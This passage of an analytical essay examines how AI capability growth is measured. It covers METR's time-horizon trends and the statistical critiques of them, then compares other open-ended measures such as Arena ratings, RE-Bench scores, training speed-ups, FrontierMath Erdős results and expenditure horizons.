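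The UK AI Security Institute (2026) reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that the newest models could complete longer cybersecurity tasks than the earlier trend predicted. Growth on a separate set of tasks makes it less likely that METR's trend comes only from peculiarities of its own tasks. However, the institute's time horizons have the same weakness as METR's, because estimating them also requires tasks that the best models fail.

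Without longer tasks to measure time horizons directly, some forecasters infer them from capability indexes. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives the familiar rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling, in this case of METR's 80% horizon. Naam also cites Benjamin Todd, founder of the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, who used Anthropic's internal version of the index to estimate that the best models can now complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. Naam objects that such figures greatly overstate what models achieve in real work, though they could still predict METR's measurements.

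The rule of thumb has done fairly well on that narrower question. GPT-6 Astra is 17 index points above GPT-5, which under the rule means 3.4 doublings of the time horizon, or a factor of about 10.6. If the rule also holds at 50% success, GPT-5's horizon of 214 minutes implies about 38 hours for Astra, or about 30 hours if the March correction lowered GPT-5's figure by the full 20%.

METR published new measurements on 20 November 2026 (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), under a title that begins *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and adds that they "are getting harder to measure". Faisal (2026), citing the news site The Information, reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. A working week is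 about 40 hours, close to the 30 to 38 hours that the index implies. The match is encouraging but loose, because "about a working week" is a rounded figure and the interval for GPT-5's horizon was so wide that the same calculation gives anything from 21 to 84 hours.

Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update also includes tasks estimated to take people far longer than any in the original set, along with more open-ended ones. In one open-ended task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. So a model can have a horizon of a working week on tasks with checkable answers and still fail at work that requires judgement. METR's claim that the choice of tasks matters most applies more strongly to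 this difference between kinds of task than to the difference between logistic fits.

### The cost of longer tasks

Longer tasks would restore the missing data, but timing people on them takes many hours of skilled work. Suppose METR wanted three successful attempts at each of 30 tasks that take 40 hours. If half of all attempts fail, as in the original study, METR would need about six attempts per task, or 7,200 hours in total. That is nearly three times the 2,529 hours behind the original set. The total would be lower if some people gave up early, but people probably also fail longer tasks more often.

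The measured times would still be rough. With three successful attempts per task, and the variation between people that METR found, only 80% of the measured lengths would be within a factor of about 1.8 of the true ones. Asking researchers to estimate the lengths, as METR did for most of its long tasks in version 1.1, costs much less but widens the factor to about four.

A long task has to be one piece of work in which later steps depend on what earlier ones revealed, and an automatic scorer must still be able to check the result. Designers can't save money by joining short tasks together. METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people could work on them in parallel.

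Longer horizons also take more human work to measure. If horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow about tenfold in a year. An evaluator who wants to keep the same number of timed tasks just beyond the best models' reach would need about ten times as many hours of human work each year as the year before. Each attempt would also take longer. At a horizon of 400 hours, one person would need ten working weeks for a single attempt, and the horizon would grow by more than half in that time.

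## What a rising time horizon says about the shape of progress

With enough long tasks, METR could measure a horizon of several weeks, but forecasters would still not know how much progress that rise represents. Going from a day to a week might take much more new ability than going from an hour to a day, or much less, depending on how evenly human time measures difficulty. The forecast also depends on which curve the horizons follow, and several very different curves fit the measurements so far.

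### From human time to difficulty

When METR fits a success curve, it assumes that each doubling of a task's human time adds the same amount of difficulty for a model. Nguyen and Fithian dropped this assumption and reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models. Their main fit is a kind of Rasch model, in which success falls off with difficulty at the same rate for every AI model. A task's difficulty is a smooth function of its human time, plus random deviations for the task and its family of similar tasks. They fitted this function as a spline, a flexible curve made of joined pieces, and let the results determine its shape.

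The average difficulty of a task for models rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of human time over most of the range, but is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. A half-hour task is therefore only slightly harder for models, on average, than a three-minute one. A model whose horizon grows from 3 to 30 minutes has improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both horizons grew tenfold.

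To test their spline, Nguyen and Fithian repeatedly left out about a fifth of the 79 task families and predicted the results on them from the rest. They scored the predictions with four scoring rules and three ways of weighting the tasks. In all 12 combinations, the spline did better than METR's logistic curve with a single slope for all models, which had been the best predictor in METR's comparison. Most of the gain came from models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. For most individual models the improvement could be chance, and for the strongest models the two curves are nearly the same, so the spline changes the earlier part of the trend more than the latest horizons.

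The fit also treats a model's repeated attempts at one task as partly redundant. If the attempts were independent, a model would pass all or fail all of its attempts at a task about 60% of the time. The actual figure is 83%, so eight attempts at one task provide much less information than attempts at eight different tasks.

Nguyen and Fithian then plotted the models' abilities, shifted and stretched to match METR's scale. These rescaled abilities reproduce METR's published horizons almost exactly, with an R² of 0.996, and match them better than the new method's own horizons do. This is because a model's estimated ability depends on its results on every task, so a flat stretch covering a small part of the range hardly affects it. The match suggests that METR's chart shows ability, relabelled in hours, more accurately than it shows human time. It does not independently confirm that METR measures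 ability well, because both sets of numbers come from the same passes and fails. If the chart does mainly show ability, a straight line on it means that models gain about the same number of logits each year, much like steady progress on the ECI.

The conversion from human time to difficulty is unknown beyond METR's longest tasks, which take about 30 hours. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason for it to stay straight for tasks longer than a day, and they warn that checks on a straight-line model would not detect a bend. Suppose ability rises steadily and the horizon doubles every four months where the conversion is straight. If the conversion is only a quarter as steep between one day and one week, the horizon will double every month in that range. If it is twice as steep, the doubling will take eight months. The first case would look like an explosion in capability and the second like a slowdown,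 although the models improve at the same rate in both.

### Where human time predicts less

Nguyen and Fithian examine only how human time relates to difficulty. They assume that the tasks represent real work, that a single number describes a task's difficulty, and that human time means the same thing for every task. Much of the construct validity of time horizons, meaning whether they measure what they are supposed to measure, depends on these assumptions. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) itself calls human time "a very imperfect proxy" for how difficult a task is for models.

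An experiment by Kwa and colleagues shows how much time horizons depend on the definition of human time. They applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, using annotators' estimates of how long each repair would take an engineer with a few hours' experience of the software. METR's contractors lacked that experience and took much longer on the easiest problems. The estimates for those problems were therefore too short. This made the horizons of weak models too short as well, while those of strong models were about right.

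| Model | Horizon on METR's tasks | Horizon on SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 6.4 minutes | 0.8 minutes |
| o1 | 39 minutes | 51 minutes |

Between these two models, the horizon grew about sixfold on METR's tasks and about 60-fold on SWE-bench Verified. The doubling time was about 143 days for 2024 models on METR's tasks and about 70 days on SWE-bench Verified. Errors in the task times have less effect on the trend for METR's tasks, because those tasks cover a wide range of lengths, from seconds to 30 hours.

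Tasks also differ in ways that human time does not capture. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 features that make real work messy, such as a changing environment or irreversible mistakes. The average task had about 3 of these features, but they think writing a good research paper would have 9 to 15. Among tasks of equal length, models' success rate was about 8 percentage points lower for each extra feature. The trend over time was similar for messy and tidy tasks, though. On tasks shorter than an hour, success rates rose by about 40 points in both groups between January 2023 and May 2025. Kwa and colleagues caution that they chose the features partly because current models seemed to struggle with them.

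The differences between fields are larger still. Thomas Kwa, the paper's lead author, summarised them in a January 2026 note for METR. Horizons in mathematics are fairly similar to those in software, but horizons for computer tasks that depend on vision are 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because models perceive images poorly. Kwa estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world. On SWE-Lancer, a set of paid freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success rate. Kwa does not know why, since price should be a decent proxy for the hours an engineer would need.

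Nguyen and Fithian cite two other cases in which the time a task takes humans predicted AI success poorly. One is METR's earlier result on video questions. The other is a preliminary study by Mertens and colleagues from April 2026, which used thousands of workers' evaluations of AI on a broad range of economically relevant tasks.

When human time predicts a model's success poorly, a small gain in success rate can greatly lengthen the horizon. Suppose a model improves from 50% to 60% at some task length. If each doubling of human time lowers the logit of success by 0.5, the horizon grows by about three-quarters. If each doubling lowers it by only 0.1, the horizon grows about 17-fold. A forecaster could therefore find a very steep trend in a field where human time is almost unrelated to difficulty. Measuring the models' abilities can still be useful in such a field, but converting them into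 hours is not.

### METR's case for an exponential

Kwa and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the time horizon against release date, which makes the trend exponential. They justify the exponential mainly by its simplicity and good fit. It has only two parameters and explains at least 96% of the variation, while linear and hyperbolic curves fit poorly. They had only 12 frontier models, so they expected any curve with more parameters to overfit. They also considered a logistic curve, but its early part looks like an exponential, so they thought it "essentially impossible" to predict a plateau before horizons showed signs of levelling off.

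The estimated doubling time has become shorter as METR has added models and tasks.

| Task set | Models released | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2019–2025 | 207 days | 3.4-fold |
| Original, without the shortest tasks | 2023–2025 | 172 days | 4.4-fold |
| Time Horizon 1.1 | Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Time Horizon 1.1 | Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
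| Time Horizon 1.1 | Since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |

The first estimate of the doubling time had a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days, so the original paper could not rule out that the faster pace since 2023 was noise. The newer figures make noise a much less likely explanation. If a single exponential described the whole period, the estimated doubling time would not depend so strongly on the starting year. The good fit since 2019 is therefore stronger evidence of fast growth over six years than of a constant growth rate.

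Long-range forecasts depend far more on how fast the time horizon grows than on its current length. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, a horizon that starts at o1's 39 minutes and doubles every 218 days reaches one month (167 working hours) after 4.8 years. Halving the starting horizon would delay that date by 0.6 years, but doubling the doubling time would delay it by 4.8 years.

A forum post, *METR Time Horizons*, averages METR's two most recent trends and finds that time horizons double every 3.5 months, or grow about tenfold a year. The author expected the pace to fall back in 2026 or 2027, reasoning that developers could not keep rapidly scaling up reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful attempts, once it took up a sizeable share of their computing budget. The slowdown had not appeared by late 2026, when the latest reported doubling time was about 3.6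 months.

### A sigmoid with its midpoint in the past

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, a preprint from February 2026, argues that a plateau fits METR's data as well as continued growth does. It fits a logistic curve to the horizons of 15 frontier models released up to November 2025. The curve's inflection point, or midpoint, falls on 6 June 2025, eight months before the preprint came out.

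The logistic fits more closely than METR's exponential, with a typical error of about 5 minutes instead of 18. But this comparison favours the logistic, because the preprint fitted it by minimising errors in minutes, while METR fitted the exponential by minimising errors in the logarithm of the horizon. Five minutes is a small error for GPT-5, whose horizon was over two hours, but it is about as long as GPT-4's horizon. A fit in minutes therefore depends almost entirely on the few models with the longest horizons. The preprint acknowledges that the comparison is unfair and uses the same data to fit and test the curves. It aims to show that a plateau is plausible, not to make a rigorous forecast.

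Its second model offers a reason for a plateau. It treats the time horizon as the product of two technologies:

horizon = γ₁ · base · (1 + γ₂ · reasoning)

Base capability comes from larger models and better data, and reasoning capability from the training behind reasoning models. Each follows its own sigmoid over time, and the reasoning term is zero for models without such training. The fitted inflection points are 21 November 2024 for base capability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. The preprint proves that a product of several sigmoids with evenly spaced inflection points grows more and more slowly until the last inflection point, then levels off. On this view, the steady trend on METR's chart came from one new technology taking over as another slowed down, and growth will continue only if another breakthrough as large as reasoning follows. The preprint leaves it to experts in the field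 to judge whether that will happen.

The simple sigmoid is a logistic curve, so it levels off at twice its height at the inflection. On METR's original task set, o3 had a horizon of 94 minutes in April 2025 and GPT-5 had one of 138 minutes in August. The curve's height at its inflection in early June was probably between those values, which puts the plateau between about 3 and 4.6 hours. Before the preprint appeared, Claude Opus 4.5 had reached 4 hours 49 minutes on the same task set, although the interval around that estimate ran from under two hours to over 20.

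Within a few months, later models went well beyond the plateau predicted by the simple sigmoid. The enlarged task set raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%, and the same adjustment puts the plateau at about 5 to 7 hours. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a horizon of 12 hours, or just over 7 on the private tasks alone. METR then estimated Claude Mythos Preview's horizon at 16 hours or more, with an interval starting at 8.5.

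The two-technology model has done less badly. It roughly agreed with METR's exponential until early July 2026, when doubling every seven months from GPT-5's level gives a horizon of about 7 hours. In the model, reasoning was then near its inflection point, so its further growth could at most double the total, to about 14 hours. On the enlarged task set, these figures are about 11 and 22 hours. Claude Mythos Preview's 16 hours is not clearly above that limit, but GPT-6 Astra's reported horizon of a working week is above it. Horizons this long are hard to measure, so the evidence against this model is weaker than the evidence against the simple sigmoid.

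A forecaster could refit either sigmoid to the new points and get a later inflection and a higher plateau, as happened with the early fits in Sandberg and colleagues' simulations. The failed forecast is a reason to distrust the fitted date, but it does not show that growth will never slow.

### Four trajectories that fit equally well

Moss (2026, *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*) reached a similar conclusion without favoring any one trajectory. Moss fitted a Bayesian item response model to METR's results and tried four shapes for how ability grows over time. In the linear version, ability rises at a constant rate, so the time horizon grows exponentially. Growth in ability speeds up in the quadratic version, can speed up or slow down in the power-law version, and levels off in the saturating version.

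All four predicted left-out results about equally well, but their forecasts for when models will reach a 50% horizon of a given length differ widely. The next table shows these forecasts, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Trajectory | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
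| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Saturating | Almost never | Almost never |

The forecasting group AI Futures has linked a horizon of 125 years to fully automated coding. Going from one month to 125 years takes about 10.5 doublings. The linear trajectory, with its constant doubling time of about 4.3 months, gets there in 46 months, while the quadratic one takes 25.

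Moss also tried a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. The data barely changed the range of dates Moss had assumed at the start, so they contain almost no information about such a date. The intervals in the table are also too narrow, because the analysis treats the human times as exact.

A commenter from METR pointed out that Moss had used only the newer task set, and that some of these shapes should fit the older data, which go back to GPT-2, badly. Moss repeated the analysis with all the models and found that the four shapes still fit about equally well. The early models put a kink in the trend that no single smooth curve fits well.

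Moss's "one month" is probably round-the-clock time, about 720 hours. If it meant 167 working hours, the linear trajectory would put the best models of late 2025 at under an hour, but METR had measured over five hours. Starting from 40 hours in September 2026, a doubling time of 3.6 months leads to 720 hours at the end of 2027, close to the quadratic and power-law dates and about nine months before the linear one. Because this projection is itself exponential, it suggests that models are ahead of Moss's linear fit, not that growth is faster than exponential.

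The title of Moss's post also says that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long. Tasks of the same length vary in difficulty, so a model's average success over all of them can be much lower than its success on a typical one. For what appears to be Claude Opus 4.5, Moss's method gives an 80% horizon of about 110 minutes on typical tasks and about 5 minutes over all tasks, compared with METR's 42 minutes. METR's researchers replied that their curve already includes every task of each length, and Moss conceded that METR had not measured typical tasks.

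A statistician who works with METR built a similar model and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. He suspected that Moss had counted errors in METR's estimates of human time as real differences in task difficulty. If so, the 5-minute figure is too low, and the tenfold claim is probably overstated. Such an error would also affect Moss's forecasts, in which using all tasks instead of typical ones delays the one-month date at 80% success by 11 to 20 months, depending on the trajectory.

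### Horizons relative to people

METR's measure uses the same 50% success threshold at every task length, but people also succeed less often as tasks get longer. A logistic curve fitted to attempts by METR's contractors falls to 50% success at 98 minutes and 22% at 16 hours. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, a forum post, proposes a human-relative horizon, the task length at which a model's success curve falls below the human one. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 137 minutes and a human-relative horizon of about 4.5 hours.

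Let h be a 50% horizon and b the fall in the logit of success with each doubling of task length, with subscript m for the model and p for people. The curves then cross at length H:

log₂ H = (b_m · log₂ h_m − b_p · log₂ h_p) / (b_m − b_p)

As the model's slope approaches the human slope, the denominator approaches zero and H grows without limit. A model that is ahead of people on short tasks, and whose success falls no faster than theirs as tasks get longer, is ahead at every length, so its human-relative horizon is infinite.

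Claude Opus 4.5's success curve has a slope of 0.40, close to the human slope of 0.38, while GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's is 0.58. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max has a human-relative horizon of 440 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5 has one of 444 billion minutes, or about 845,000 years. At that length, the curves predict that people and Claude Opus 4.5 would each succeed about once in 200,000 attempts. If Claude Opus 4.5's slope were 0.42, its horizon would be about 16 years. The author warns against reading much into the exact figure of 845,000 years.

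Before that result, the human-relative horizon had doubled every 1.9 months, while METR's measure had doubled every 6.8 months over the same period. A hyperbolic curve, which reaches infinity at a finite date, fitted the human-relative horizon much better than an exponential did, although the author says the comparison is sensitive to which models are included. On the hyperbolic curve, models would beat METR's contractors at every task length by September 2026.

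The human curve is the weak part of the proposal. METR doubts that its contractors had enough incentive to finish long tasks, and it encouraged them to give up on tasks they were unlikely to complete in a reasonable time. If motivated people would succeed on 50% of 16-hour tasks instead of 22%, Claude Opus 4.5's human-relative horizon falls to 36 minutes, shorter than GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 39. The predicted date for AI beating people at every task length moves much less, to December 2026, or to April 2027 if people would succeed on 80%. One commenter questioned whether a human success curve makes sense for very long tasks, since it is unclear what it would mean for a hired person to have a 50% chance of completing a year-long task.

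METR's own measure could also become infinite. Kwa and colleagues argue that an AI able to complete every task that human experts can, with at least 50% success, would have no finite 50% horizon. If anyone builds such a system, horizons must eventually grow faster than exponentially. According to the forum post, a 50% horizon would probably never become infinite, because people's success rate falls below 50% on long tasks. The two positions assume different human standards. An AI that matched the best expert on each task would succeed at tasks of any length that some expert could manage, while one that matched METR's average contractor would not.

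Kwa accepts the argument that growth will eventually be faster than exponential but says there is little data on how fast it would be. He notes that changing the parameter for this growth in AI Futures' forecasting model moves the predicted date of the first fully automated coder between 2028 and 2050.

### What Kwa claims for the trend

In his note, Kwa stands by the long-run trend, in which the time horizon doubles every six to seven months, and by its extension to 167 working hours in 2030. He is less confident in the horizon measured for any particular model. Claude Opus 4.5 was measured at 4 hours 49 minutes, but he had "no idea" whether the true figure was 3.5 hours or 6.5.

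The growth rate he defends now looks too slow. Starting from a time horizon of one working week in autumn 2026, even one doubling every seven months leads to 167 hours, or about one working month, around the end of 2027. The original paper had already noted that the faster trend of 2024 and 2025 could bring a one-month horizon in 2027 or even late 2026.

Kwa also lists conclusions that the results do not support. A four-hour horizon means that a model can replace about four hours of one person's continuous work, half the time. It doesn't mean that the model can work alone for four hours, because models usually finish much faster than people. It also doesn't mean that people can hand over every task shorter than four hours, because some work is worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more. Doubling the horizon does not double the work that AI automates, since the remaining failures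 may be more complex and take people longer to fix.

Kwa is most cautious about horizons of months or years, because most projects of that length involve other people, while all of METR's tasks at the time were self-contained. A model with a three-year horizon might be able to do a person's job independently, or it might need the same feedback from a manager that a person would. He says there is no right answer to which is true, because none of the tasks included exchanges with a person.

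## Other measures without a fixed maximum

Time horizons are one of several measures without a fixed maximum. Others rate models by their wins against each other, compare them with human experts, record how much faster they make a program run, count the open problems they solve, or measure their results in money. Each avoids the ceiling of a fixed test but has its own limit, usually from the judges, the starting point or the budget.

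### Head-to-head ratings

Arena, the voting site formerly called Chatbot Arena, ranks models by visitors' choices between two anonymous answers to their own prompts, an approach introduced in *Chatbot Arena* (2024). The ratings use the Elo formula from chess, which predicts model A's share of wins against model B from their ratings R:

expected share for A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A model's expected share of the points is 50% against an opponent with the same rating, 76% with a lead of 200 points and 91% with a lead of 400. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) also gives the classic rule for updating a rating after each match, R + K(S − E). Here R is the current rating, S is the result (1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw, 0 for a loss), E is the expected share and K controls how much one result changes the rating. Arena instead fits all the ratings to all the votes at once, using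 the same formula for the expected share.

A rating has no maximum because the formula uses only the differences between ratings. A model that beats the current leader in ten votes out of eleven is rated 400 points above it, and a later model could beat that one by the same margin. The zero point is arbitrary for the same reason, since adding 1,000 to every rating changes no prediction.

Pimpale and colleagues caution that a rating is meaningful only within the pool of rivals that produced it. *Mixture of Masters* (2026), which reviews chess-playing language models, concludes that their ratings cannot be fairly compared across papers because researchers used different opponents and rating systems. Arena's pool gains new models almost every week, and its voting rules also change. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* reports that in May 2026 the site began counting votes from ordinary chats that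 it had converted into battles. These votes favoured the model on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier answers, so Arena corrected for both biases and warned that scores might shift slightly.

Voters' standards also change. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) examines 1.26 million Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models that stayed the same throughout. For the same pair, the share of voters who rejected both answers as bad rose by 1.7 percentage points a month. Individual voters also became harsher over time. But among votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share showed no trend in 2024, so the ranking held steady.

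Relative ratings can show progress that absolute scores miss. Chen and colleagues estimate that the average model of August 2024 would score 78% against the average model of May 2023, a gain of about 220 rating points. Over the same period, the share of votes that rejected both answers went from 19.4% to 20.6%, so a forecaster who followed only that share would have seen no progress.

Ratings reach their limit when voters can no longer tell which answer is better. Suppose voters notice a difference on only 10% of prompts and choose at random on the rest. Even a model that wins every prompt where they notice a difference gets only 55% of the votes, so it cannot lead its rival by more than 35 points.

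Judging by recent ratings, this limit may be close. Codesota's *The Arena Ledger* (2026) put the leading text model, Claude Opus 4.6, at 1502 in March 2026. A later Arena list, from September or after, rates Claude Fable 5 at 1506 and Opus 4.6 at 1505. Fable 5 came out four months after Opus 4.6, and at its recent rate the ECI would rise nearly five points in that time. A one-point lead on Arena means voters would prefer Fable 5 about 50.1% of the time. With 10,000 votes, a rating has a standard error of about 4 points, so the lead could be due to chance. The two models may be equally good at everyday chat, but then their ratings are weak evidence about abilities that everyday chat does not use.

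Scores from AI judges have a similar problem. In *Preserving What Matters* (2026), a language model scored summaries for qualities such as faithfulness and completeness. The better models' scores were too close together to be of much use for choosing the best one.

### Scores relative to human experts

RE-Bench, METR's machine-learning benchmark, measures how much a model improves on the code it starts with, compared with what an expert achieved:

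score = (model's result − starting result) / (expert's result − starting result)

The best score rose from 0.61 to 1.13 during 2025, but it can't rise forever because each task has a best possible result, which the benchmark's designers could only estimate. Pimpale and colleagues used an average maximum of 1.67, which implies that experts had achieved about 60% of the possible improvement. Epoch AI's average of 1.82 implies about 55%. A score of 1.13 is therefore 68% of the maximum by the first estimate and 62% by the second.

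The unit also depends on how long the experts worked. If more time had let them achieve 75% of the possible improvement instead of 60%, the maximum would fall from 1.67 to 1.33 and the score of 1.13 would become 0.90, which is below expert level. This matters because METR reports that agents beat people on RE-Bench when time budgets are small and fall behind when they are large.

### Speed-ups

A speed-up is a program's original running time divided by its new one. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports an average speed-up of about 3x for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and about 52x for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, which is a doubling every 2.7 months. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to reach 4x.

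The measured speed-up depends on how slow the starting code is. If Anthropic had started with code that was twice as fast, and the models had ended with the same programs, their speed-ups would have been 1.5x and 26x. The ratio between the two models would still be about 17, so Anthropic advises readers to compare models with each other and with the human researcher instead of relying on the absolute figure. It also warns that 52x is not a speed-up of real training.

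The NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition, shows the same effect over a longer period. Contestants try to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy as quickly as possible on eight specified chips. METR (2026) reviewed the competition's 77 records, which cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes between May 2024 and March 2026, a 31-fold speed-up. Compared with the original training of GPT-2 in 2019, one analyst estimates a 707-fold speed-up and another estimates a roughly 75-fold fall in cost.

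Much of the early progress came from adopting existing techniques. METR splits the 31x into three factors that multiply together: 6.7x from techniques that contestants imported from elsewhere, 3.0x from ideas they adapted and 1.6x from ideas they invented. Only one of the first 20 records was an invention, compared with a third of the later ones.

Running time also has a floor, because training requires some minimum amount of calculation and the chips can do only so much per second. If the floor were 30 seconds, a contestant who started from the 45-minute program could gain at most 90x, while one who started from the March 2026 record could gain at most about 2.9x. Nobody knows where the real floor is. Each further 1% has taken roughly the same human effort as the time fell from three minutes to about one and a half, so there is no sign yet of a floor, but this covers only one halving. Forecasters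 have the same difficulty early in an S-curve, when steady progress is weak evidence of where the limit is.

Measurement also gets harder near the floor. At 85 seconds, a 1% improvement is less than a second, and running times vary from run to run. METR later had six models try to improve the 78th record, and the apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared when it repeated the timings. Claude Opus 4.8 made a real gain of about 1.5%, and GPT-5.5 about 1%. These gains are much smaller than Anthropic's 52x speedup, largely because people had already spent two years improving the program.

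The time allowed also matters. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* covers 153 runs by 18 models on the speedrun's optimizer contest, and scores each by the percentage of a gap that the model closed. The figures imply that the gap runs from 3,290 (0%) to 2,600 (100%), where lower is better. Claude Fable 5 closed 81.7% of the gap and Claude Opus 5 closed 53.6%. After 24 hours, Fable 5 had closed about 41% and Opus 5 about 36%. Fable 5's run lasted 8.7 days and Opus 5's lasted 2.9, so the difference in time may explain much of the final lead.

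### Unsolved problems

A test of open problems, such as the 68 conjectures in FrontierMath Erdős, has no answer key for a model to memorise when the test begins. GPT-6 Astra scored 3% on it by solving two conjectures, with one attempt at each. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that further attempts with larger budgets brought Astra's total to five. The three extra solutions cost between $363 and $1,384 each, which is over the official budget of $300. Astra's score is therefore 3% or 7%, depending on the budget and the number of attempts.

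The count can't go above 68, and the usable set shrinks as people solve the problems. Epoch AI counted 17 solved problems by 29 October 2026, many of them solved through OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs that month. Later models may have seen those proofs in training, so Epoch AI plans to drop such problems and compare all models on the rest. Without the 17, Astra's score falls from 3% to 0%. A new model that could solve exactly those 17 on its own would get 0%, although it would have scored 25% on the full set. Dropping solved problems keeps the comparison fair but removes the easiest items, so the test gets harder over time.

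Nobody knows how hard an open problem is until someone solves it. Thomas Bloom chose the 68 problems for their apparent difficulty and interest, and Adamczewski and Bloom acknowledge that some may have surprisingly simple solutions. Others may be impossible to settle, because a conjecture can be neither provable nor disprovable from the axioms that Lean uses. Three of the conjectures also concern the same question about colouring the plane, and a proof of one would settle all three.

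The solutions to problems in a related set, FrontierMath: Open Problems, are objects that a computer can check, such as a graph or an algorithm. Its designers estimate that 10% to 40% of its 50 problems have no solution of the required kind, which puts the effective ceiling between 60% and 90%. Requiring Lean proofs avoids part of this problem because a model can also succeed by disproving a conjecture, but it adds the work of writing the proof in Lean. An OpenAI model's 18-page solution to an earlier Erdős problem took 1.2 million lines in Lean.

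### Earnings and costs

Money is an attractive unit because it has no maximum and means the same thing in every field. With SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs, a forecaster can measure a model's work by how much clients paid for the jobs it completes. The total cannot exceed the combined price of the jobs, though, so the measure saturates like any other fixed test. Profit from a real business has no such cap, but it depends on the number of customers, the starting capital and what competitors charge. If many firms use the same model, competition may lower their profits even as the model improves.

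In July 2026, METR (2026) proposed the expenditure horizon, the budget in dollars at which an AI agent and a human researcher would make equal progress on the same problem. Agents tend to do better with small budgets because they find the easy improvements cheaply, while people keep making progress as spending grows. On the speedrun, METR estimated from interviews that a 1% improvement takes about 16 hours of human work, or roughly $2,500. Six models had horizons from $0 to $3,300, after runs that cost up to $10,000 each.

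The estimate is very sensitive to the assumed cost of human work, as the next table shows.

| Assumed human cost of a 1% gain | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

Cutting the assumed cost from $2,500 to $1,000 reduces Opus 4.8's expenditure horizon by a factor of about 27 and puts GPT-5.5 ahead. Choosing a starting record is also difficult. When METR started agents from a record set in 2024, it found signs that they knew about later improvements, but a recent record already contains work by other AI agents. If agents' progress no longer slows faster than people's, the two curves never cross and the expenditure horizon does not exist.

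A forecaster can instead fix the level of performance and track what it costs. On Arena's price list, Claude Fable 5 costs $40 per million tokens and GLM-5.3 Flash, 31 rating points behind it, costs $0.21. Voters would prefer Fable 5 about 54% of the time, at 190 times the price. The price of a fixed level can keep falling by large factors, but it can't stay below the cost of chips and electricity for long, and companies may set prices for reasons other than cost. The level must also mean the same thing over time, and an Arena rating does so only while the pool and the voting rules stay similar.

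The cost per solved problem is much higher when it includes failed attempts. Astra's successful attempts on the Erdős conjectures cost $47 to $1,384 each, but all its attempts together cost more than $220,000, or about $44,000 for each of the five conjectures it solved.

### The limits compared

| Measure | Unit | Hidden limit | What the limit depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena rating | Points, with 400 equal to odds of 10 to 1 | Largest lead that voters can notice | Voters, their prompts and the rival models |
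| RE-Bench score | An expert's improvement on the starting code | Best possible result, perhaps 1.67 to 1.82 | The tasks and how long the experts worked |
| Training speed-up | Multiple of the starting speed | Shortest possible running time | Starting code, hardware and accuracy target |
| FrontierMath Erdős | Share of conjectures solved | Number of conjectures that are solvable and still open | The curator's choice, the budget and published solutions |
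| Earnings on a set of jobs | Dollars | Combined price of the jobs | Which jobs the designers include |
| Expenditure horizon | Dollars | Point at which the human and AI curves stop crossing | Human costs and the starting record |
| Cost of a fixed score | Dollars | Cost of chips and electricity | Companies' prices and the stability of the score |
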